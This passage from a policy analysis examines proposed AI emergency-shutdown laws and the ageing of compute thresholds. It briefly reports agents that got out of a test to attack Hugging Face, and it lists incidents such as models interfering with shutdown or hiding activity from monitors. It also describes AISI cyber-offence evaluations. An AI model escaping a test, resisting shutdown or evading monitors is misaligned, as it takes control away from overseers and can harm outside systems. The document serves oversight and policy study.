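5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It can also ask the Secretary to withdraw any order, and must get an answer within 14 days.

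An order could apply to particular users or uses, so officials could restrict a model without turning it off. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage a repeat of the June directive but might not prevent it. An administration could again cite the risk of a model reaching foreign intelligence services, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

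The bill's compute threshold is a more serious weakness. The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that figure but not lower it. Capability jumps are the main reason for having emergency powers, and this bill would not cover any that a developer achieved with less compute.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. Without that ability, they could not carry out an order to stop a model. The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions annually and could tighten or relax them.

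The Secretary could act only after a covered incident, and would not have to predict a disaster as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding what it is doing from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a loss of control, when a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

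The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", but its own best example, the attack on Hugging Face, began in a test. A company could argue that the exclusion applied, while the government would reply that the test ended when the agents got out. Legislators could settle this by stating that any effect on an outside system counts as an incident.

#### California's recommendations

In a September executive order, Governor Newsom asked experts how the state could ensure that companies shut down dangerous models before those models caused more harm. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and on a separate law creating a register of AI auditors.

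California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare shutdown protocols and have them verified. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

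The cap would address a capability jump closest to its source, since automated research could produce one inside a company before the company released anything. But the state would need something to measure, so a shutdown power could be ready much sooner. The state might limit the computing power that AI agents can use for research without human approval, but developers would then argue over what counts as research or approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected to a proposed federal framework on the grounds that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist and that the necessary tools would take years to build.

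#### The Commission's power to restrict models

The European Commission already has an emergency power over general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure.

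The power covers general-purpose models both above and below the 10^25 threshold, but it concerns only their availability on the EU market. The Commission could keep Europeans from using a model, but it could not stop an American company from training the model or running it internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop both.

### Progress by December 2026

Neither federal bill had become law by December. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass it that year. But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against rushing AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over a "hoax". The House then had only a week left before its election break. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed in September that the FRONTIER Act had been in committee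 since its introduction. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

California's Legislature would also need to pass a bill before the state could use the new powers. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could adopt, weaken or ignore the recommendations. The Commission needs no further legislation to use its power, but no order restricting a model appears to have become public by December. The Commission had instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

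### Recognising an emergency

An emergency power takes effect only when officials recognise the emergency. The FAA warned pilots about the 737 MAX after the first crash, in October 2018, but let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months, until the second crash. The agency had a well-documented accident to investigate and long experience of investigating crashes. An official trying to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon would have much less evidence and experience to draw on.

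In June, the warning about Anthropic's models reportedly came from another company. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment and that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. A competitor or business partner may give useful warnings, but it may also have commercial reasons for giving them. A government that depends on such tips could miss a jump in capability that no other company has noticed.

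The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by having private verifiers examine developers continuously. A verifier that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This is better than waiting for a public release, because the verifier would have access to internal records. But only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A smaller laboratory that made a breakthrough would still have to report serious incidents, but a dangerous capability might appear long before an incident did.

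### Misuse and hesitation

The FRONTIER Act's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is wider than it sounds. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain disasters. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. An aggressive Secretary could use that reading against almost any powerful model, while a cautious one might follow the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and wait too long. Congress could reduce both dangers by specifying how soon the harm must be possible and how likely it must be.

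The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem with loss of control. A coding agent could be pursuing an unintended goal whether it deletes a file it was told to keep or copies itself to another computer. The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over the deleted file, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate before any judge could.

The danger of misuse is real. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a law on goods essential to national defence to force the company to supply its models. Days later, the government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from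 doing business with it.

On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The case involved a procurement power, and the FRONTIER Act would require better evidence. But the case shows that officials can use national security as a pretext against an AI company, which is a strong reason not to give them a vaguely worded shutdown power.

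Officials may also hesitate to shut down a model when they should, because doing so is dangerous once hospitals, banks and security teams rely on it. Axios reported that June's shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The AI Kill Switch Act has Homeland Security consider slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving essential services to an earlier model. Planning these alternatives in advance would probably reduce hesitation more than increasing the penalties would.

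### Short orders and quick review

Courts provide a check, but they can be slow or deferential. The California judge had temporarily blocked the supply-chain measures before her August ruling, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause a related designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. Judges could easily reason the same way if the government claimed that a model might help kill thousands of people. They might also stop a justified order because officials had not yet gathered enough evidence.

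Supporters answer that orders can be short, promptly reviewed and set to expire automatically. These are good safeguards, but each bill lacks one of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce lifted the June export controls after 18 days, and an order that short under the bill could end before the department finished its hearing or a judge considered the evidence. The hearing officer would also work for the Secretary who issued the order.

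Developers could go to court sooner under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary would have five days to reply, and the company could petition the appeals court at any point in the first 60 days. The order would stay in force during these challenges and would have no expiry date. If the company lost, or didn't dare to sue, an order meant as a temporary response to one incident could become permanent.

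Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit with the AI Kill Switch Act's early access to a court. An official could then stop a model on incomplete evidence but would have to defend the decision within days. The number of renewals would still need a firm limit, because governments get used to emergencies. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 remained in force more than 45 years later through annual renewals. The FRONTIER Act also allows unlimited renewals. Requiring a vote in Congress after the second renewal would let officials keep a dangerous model off the market for up to 315 days before legislators had to take responsibility for the decision.

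## How quickly a fixed compute threshold stops marking the frontier

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Act and the three state laws all use a fixed compute threshold to help decide which models they cover. As models improve, such a threshold can become over-inclusive, covering models that are now ordinary. It can also become under-inclusive, missing dangerous models that stay below it. People who call a threshold outdated often mean only one of these problems, and fixing one tends to make the other worse.

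How soon a threshold goes out of date depends on what counts as the frontier. Researchers have proposed a relative threshold, which would include every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. When EU negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. By the relative definition, the frontier began at 5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26. That raised the start of the frontier to 4.6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold, about six months before the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply.

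The American threshold of 10^26 operations has lasted better. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known. If the frontier includes every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, then on that evidence it begins at 5 × 10^25, and 10^26 will stay inside it until somebody trains a model with more than 10^27. A company may already have done so without announcing it.

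In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguished thresholds above, at and below the frontier. At the time, 10^26 was above the frontier and 10^25 was at it. Measured against Grok 4, 10^26 is now at the frontier and 10^25 is below it.

### Counting the models above 10^25

Epoch AI's latest list, from mid-2025, has 33 models that Epoch estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch's database, gives a count of four models above 10^25 at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later.

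These counts are estimates. Epoch AI's researchers searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of the main leaderboards, and the most downloaded open models. Where a developer had published a model's size and the amount of training data, the researchers could calculate the compute directly. They rate only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine models comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For many of the rest, they worked backwards from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

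The number of models above the threshold can rise without the threshold being over-inclusive, since the duties might be appropriate for all the new models. The threshold also affects fewer companies than the model count suggests, because twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Those three would count as frontier developers under almost any definition. Better candidates for over-inclusion are models such as Inflection-2, which took almost exactly 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, or the one that the oil company Saudi Aramco trained with slightly more. Few people would place either near today's frontier.

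### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each threshold by estimating the available computing power and dividing it among models of different sizes. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of chip supply (3.4-fold) and the growth in past training runs (6.3-fold), with the first weighted three times as heavily. They also assume that companies use 40% of the total to train models they release, and 30% from 2027. Based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, they allocate about nine-tenths of that training compute to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The largest model alone gets between 5% and 50%. They then draw models at random until the compute runs out, and repeat this a thousand times.

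The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each year adds more models than the year before, although the percentage growth slows. The AI Office's caseload could be smaller or larger than these totals, because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe, while companies that heavily modify other people's models could add to the number. Kumar and Manning warn that Epoch's database leaves out less notable models, so their medians are probably too low. When they checked the method against 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within their intervals,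 but this is a fairly weak test because they had used data from the same years to build the model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes that other models are spread out below it as they have been since 2010. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 is close to Epoch's 30, but their 47 for the end of 2027 is well short of Epoch's 80. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement on 2026 is not independent confirmation.

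Epoch AI's forecasts vary widely with economic conditions. If investment levels off after the data centres already under construction, with only one or two companies at the frontier, there would be about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more companies, there would be about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Even the low forecast for 2030 is far more than the handful of models above 10^26 in 2025. There appears to be no public count of the models that had passed that threshold by late 2026.

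In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The EU's fixed threshold would cover about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028 in the same forecast. A regulator with a fixed budget would prefer the relative threshold.

But the forecast number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is stable largely because of the method. If the largest model always takes a similar share of the compute, and the rest is always divided in the same proportions, that number will hardly change, however fast compute grows. The actual number rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and was back down to 11 by 2023. The forecast's 90% intervals run from 6 to 35 models a year. A relative threshold should stop the steady climb in the number of models covered, but an agency using one would still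 need enough staff for a year with unusually many.

### Capable models below the threshold

Under-inclusion is harder to count because developers have no duty to report the models the threshold misses. Developers can make models below the threshold more capable in several ways, most of them legal.

The most general reason a fixed compute threshold stops marking the frontier is algorithmic efficiency, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from evasion. A developer who trains a model for less time to stay below the threshold gets a worse model, so evasion gains it little. But a developer with a better method gets an equally good model with less compute, without breaking any rule. It can report its training compute truthfully and have no further obligations unless the law covers the model in another way.

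Training after the main run can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute of the main run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU threshold after adding 1%, but it could then perform like an unenhanced model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 or more. The paper predates OpenAI's o1, and developers have since put much more compute into this later training, so the 1% figure is probably too low for the newest models.

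#### Distillation

Whether a compute threshold covers a distilled "student" model depends on how much of the compute behind its larger "teacher" counts. A recital in the AI Act includes compute used for the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. It does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, generating them adds 10^24 FLOP. The total of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of the EU threshold, even if the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

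Strong models to distil from are also easy to get. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A small company can therefore distil something close to a frontier model without a frontier developer's permission, though the result will usually be weaker than the teacher model.

The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a small model from a large one. Quantisation stores the model's numbers less precisely, and pruning removes the parameters that matter least. Both leave a smaller legal gap than distillation, because the result is still recognisably the original model and its history includes the original training run. But a company that prunes another company's model rarely uses a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guidelines it usually doesn't take on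 a provider's duties.

#### Computation at the time of use

A reasoning model can often give better answers if its operator lets it work for longer, or runs many copies and picks the best result. As in California, this computation does not count towards the EU threshold, because the AI Act's recital concerns methods used "prior to deployment". The model's legal classification would therefore be the same whether an operator allowed it a minute per question or ten hours.

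OpenAI's small reasoning models are the clearest example. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A compute threshold alone would therefore have missed o1-mini in both Europe and California, despite the model's strength at coding and mathematics.

The o1-mini case shows that a capable model can stay below a threshold, but o1-mini wasn't a catastrophic danger. No public case appears to involve a model below these thresholds causing the kind of disaster the laws are meant to prevent, and the evidence that missing such models has already exposed the public to one is thin.

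### Two updates in opposite directions

An official updating the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would need to know two rates. The first is how fast the compute used in the largest training runs is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts this at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The second is how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Epoch AI reports existing estimates of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and threefold is a convenient figure in the middle.

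A threshold that marks the frontier has to rise by the first rate, and one that tracks the capability of December 2023 has to fall by the second. After three years the results are:

| Purpose of the threshold | Slow rate | Middle rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its place relative to the frontier | 6.4 × 10^26 (4-fold) | 1.25 × 10^27 (5-fold) | 2.2 × 10^27 (6-fold) |
| Keep covering the same capability | 1.7 × 10^24 (1.8-fold) | 3.7 × 10^23 (3-fold) | 6.7 × 10^22 (5.3-fold) |

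At the middle rates, the two updated thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400, and no choice of rates in these ranges moves them in the same direction. So better measurement would help an official choose a number only after someone has decided what the threshold is for.

The estimates for tracking a fixed capability are also much more uncertain, differing by a factor of 25, compared with about 3.4 for marking the frontier. At the fast end, the threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's rule of thumb starts to count a model as general-purpose.

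Heim and Koessler give a good reason not to lower the threshold that far, even if the aim is to prevent harm. They argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly it needs to fall, because officials may learn that some models are safer than they feared, and society may get better at defending itself. GPT-4 took about twice the EU's compute threshold to train and has been in public use since March 2023. Legislators had reason to worry about models like it when they knew little about them. After more than three years of experience, they have much less reason to keep lowering the threshold to cover smaller models with the same capability.

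A more sensible starting point would be the first model that experts judge capable of serious harm. If that model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train in mid-2026, and efficiency improved threefold a year, developers could match it with 10^26 FLOP, the state laws' threshold, in about two years. Equally dangerous models could then start to fall below the threshold. Reaching that point would take about 17 months at the fastest estimated rate of improvement and almost four years at the slowest.

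The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency", which Heim and Koessler suspect may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips bring more companies over the threshold, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more dangerous. Epoch AI finds that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a run that cost $10 million then would cost about $3 million three years later. If officials raised the threshold to spare small companies, they would accept more risk.

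#### Missing figures for closed models

The frontier calculation assumes that training runs kept growing at the same pace through 2026, but the public evidence for that is poor. In December 2023, the EU threshold was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's training compute. A fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, would be 10^26 FLOP. A fifth of the compute projected by the trend would be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times higher.

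Part of the gap may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that bigger training runs were no longer bringing sufficient returns, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm. But the article argues that the race to scale up is not over. The other likely cause is secrecy. Epoch AI says its data is limited by how much companies and researchers make public, and there are no reliable public compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

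The AI Office can ask companies for their training compute figures, so it could calculate a frontier threshold far better than its critics can. If it published the largest figure each year without naming the company, others could at least check its calculation.

#### Combining compute and efficiency

Some companies avoid choosing between the two rates by measuring "effective compute", the compute that older methods would have needed for the same performance. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. A threshold in these units would keep covering the same capability without anyone changing the number.

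Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this measure yet. Someone would have to choose a test of performance and decide when during development to run it. Those decisions may require trade secrets, and a developer can deliberately make its model do badly on the chosen test. They think the measure suits a company's internal safety policy, where staff have the data and less reason to cheat. In law, it would have many of the problems of a capability test while looking as objective as a count of operations.

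### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for danger. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable and therefore riskier, but each of these relationships is rough. They still defend compute thresholds as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine most of the safeguards. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a full study of a site.

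Compute is useful as a regulatory threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Officials need a measure that early if they want the weights of a dangerous model protected from theft during training. A cloud company can also confirm how many chips the developer used, and for how long, without seeing the model.

This is a good answer to over-inclusion, provided the second stage is quick. If a developer only has to notify the regulator and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm. But under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must meet the full set of duties until the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would vary the safeguards according to test results. The regulator's workload also grows. If the median forecast is right, officials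 could have well over a hundred models to review by 2028.

The defence is weaker against under-inclusion, because a model that the first filter misses never reaches the second. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws still apply to smaller models, including product rules, liability and criminal law. They also expect large models to develop new dangers first, since they doubt that better post-training will let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If so, a regulator watching the largest models should get some warning before smaller developers catch up.

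That warning time could be shorter than the efficiency figures suggest, because once a dangerous model exists, others can distil it without waiting for better training methods. The argument also assumes that the relationship between compute and risk changes gradually, as Heim and Koessler expected in 2024. Even so, they wanted American officials to review at least every couple of months whether the US threshold needed updating.

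## Whether revision can arrive in time, under steady growth and after a jump

Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds checked every couple of months. Changing a threshold takes far longer than checking it, because it involves drafting, bargaining, voting and grace periods. Recent cases show roughly how long these steps take.

| Start | End | Time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 63 months | Yes |
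| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 15 months | Yes |
| Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, 19 November 2025 | Omnibus enters into force, 27 July 2026 | 8 months | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | California publishes its experts' recommendations, November 2026 | 4 months | No |
| Commission publishes a draft delegated act | Act enters into force | 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Yes |

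The estimate for delegated acts is based on three that the Commission adopted under the Digital Services Act. An act on supervisory fees took about six months from the published draft to its entry into force in June 2023. Rules on independent audits took about nine months, and rules on researchers' access to platform data took twelve. The Commission had first asked for evidence on data access in April 2023, 30 months before that act entered into force. Changing one number in the AI Act should need less drafting than any of these, so six months is plausible once the Commission has decided on the number.

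The AI Act's 63 months are a poor guide to how long revision takes, because legislators spent most of them creating a new regime. California's 15 months are more relevant. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) promised to work "swiftly" towards a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology". Nine months later, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the governor's own working group found that capabilities had "rapidly advanced" since the veto, and pointed to models that reason at length before they answer. SB 53 still kept the 10^26 figure, and it doesn't count the compute such models use when answering.

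California's response to the Hugging Face attack looks fastest because it consists only of nonbinding recommendations. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes that the recommendations need legislation. If legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, it will take effect almost 18 months after the attack.

### California's nineteen months

California's schedule for reviewing its definitions shows how long a full revision can take. The California Department of Technology took public input until 1 June 2026, and its report is due on 1 January 2027. Legislators can then pass a bill during 2027, and California laws generally take effect the following 1 January, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). A definition based on evidence from May 2026 would therefore take effect on 1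 January 2028, about 19 months later.

The growth in time horizons over that period is

growth = 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time in days).

At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that gives 2^(579/196), or about 8. The table shows the result for all three doubling times and how much a quicker process would help.

| Route | Lag | 196-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
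| Current schedule, ordinary bill | 19 months | 8-fold | 27-fold | 90-fold |
| Input accepted until 1 December 2026, ordinary bill | 13 months | 4-fold | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| Current schedule, urgency bill in force on 1 April 2027 | 10 months | 3-fold | 6-fold | 11-fold |
| Later input and urgency bill | 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.6-fold |

The department could gain six months by accepting input for longer, which needs no vote and leaves a month to finish the report. An urgency bill saves nine months but requires the votes of two-thirds of each chamber.

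Evidence that arrived just after the deadline could take much longer to lead to a law. If the department waited until its next report to consider it, any resulting law would ordinarily take effect in January 2029, 31 months after the original deadline. The attack on Hugging Face happened about six weeks too late for the public input form. But the statute requires the department to assess "recent evidence", so its staff can consider the attack even if nobody could submit comments on it.

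These figures illustrate how old the evidence behind a rule can get, but they don't forecast how much more dangerous AI will be in 2028. A model that handles tasks 27 times as long isn't 27 times as likely to cause a disaster, because the danger also depends on who can use it, what its safeguards block and how well potential victims defend themselves. The extrapolation also goes well beyond 16 hours, the point at which METR's January test suite stops being reliable, since 27 times 16 hours is more than ten working weeks.

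SB 53 does not mention time horizons either. For its compute threshold, the relevant rate is growth in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold a year, or about 13-fold over 19 months. If the department used its June 2026 evidence to recommend a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, that threshold would be less than a hundredth of the largest run at the time it took effect.

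Legislators could avoid most of that error by writing into the law the figure they expect to need in 2028. If training runs then grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold, the figure would be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. A slow legislature can therefore cope with fast growth, provided the growth is steady and legislators are willing to put a forecast into law.

### What a completed review would have missed

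The best-measured candidate for a capability jump came in the spring of 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress in hacking. Models attempt self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and the institute calculates a time horizon much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 16 minutes.

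In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI couldn't measure how far the two models exceeded the earlier trend, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The earlier trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

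If officials had completed an annual review at the end of February 2026 using AISI's newest estimate, they would have expected the cyber horizon to grow about sixfold before their next review. If they had finished in November, they would have expected it to grow less than threefold. In either case, two models would have made their conclusions obsolete after the review was complete.

They would also have missed an improvement within a single model. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer that considered such an upgrade minor might not publish one.

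A review of general software ability might have shown nothing unusual. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months with Mythos Preview excluded and every 4 months with it included. One extra model can't move a fitted trend much, so the comparison is weak evidence that the jump was confined to hacking. But it shows how an official who watched only the general trend could miss a sharp change in one dangerous skill.

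By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

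Part of the surprise may have come from a setup error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

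Still, these caveats don't explain why specialists kept underestimating the pace. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026) reports that progress was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute raised its forecasts throughout the year. A technology department that reviews definitions once a year is unlikely to do better.

Engadget also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The newest of those analyses were only 11 months old at the time. If cyber evidence keeps going out of date that quickly, the evidence Californians submitted by June 2026 will be outdated long before a law based on it takes effect.

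Lowering the compute threshold would not have changed how the law applied to these models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks to comply with SB 53, so the state's heaviest duties applied to them both before and after the jump. The important question for a company already covered is whether its duties still fit what its models can do.

### Reviewing more often

Under steady growth, frequent reviews keep the gap between a rule and current capabilities small. If capabilities doubled every four months and a legislature could correct a rule instantly at each annual review, capabilities would reach eight times the level the rule was written for just before each correction. Reviewing every six months would cut that to 2.8 times, and reviewing every three months to 1.7.

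If capabilities stayed flat for a while and then rose eightfold in a week, the public would immediately face an eightfold gap, however often the legislature held reviews. The gap would last six months on average with annual reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones.

Real legislatures also need time to act on a review. At California's pace, the evidence behind a definition is 19 months old when the definition takes effect. With annual updates, it is 31 months old just before the next definition takes effect. Reviewing every six months would reduce the 31 months to 25 but leave the 19 unchanged. Shortening the process by six months instead would reduce the 19 months to 13 and the 31 to 25. So California would gain more from acting faster on each report than from commissioning twice as many.

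Events can also trigger reviews. California's experts want the Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every emergency shutdown, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. The office would then not have to wait for the next scheduled review. This would help less with a jump that appeared only in a laboratory test, because no shutdown would have occurred. Any change to the statute would still need a bill.

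### Duties that last

Revising a law after a jump is less urgent if its duties still make sense. Judging by how the laws and tests have fared so far, duties concerned with people and events stay current longer than those that describe the technology.

| Part of the law | What makes it out of date | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Changes in how companies employ people | Very well |
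| Duty to assess and manage catastrophic risk | A definition of risk that leaves out new dangers | Well, if the definition is broad |
| Duty to report serious incidents | A narrow list of incidents, or a deadline that becomes too slow | The duty lasts well, the details less so |
| Lists of particular hazards | A danger the drafters didn't foresee | Until such a danger appears |
| Compute thresholds | Larger training runs and more efficient methods | A few years at most |
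| Prescribed tests | Models that pass or fail for reasons unrelated to danger, or all get top marks | Sometimes only months |

An employee who learns that a company is hiding a dangerous model needs protection whether the model was trained with 10^25 operations or 10^28. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the November recommendations would extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees. No advance in AI made these two groups more deserving of protection, so legislators could have included them from the start.

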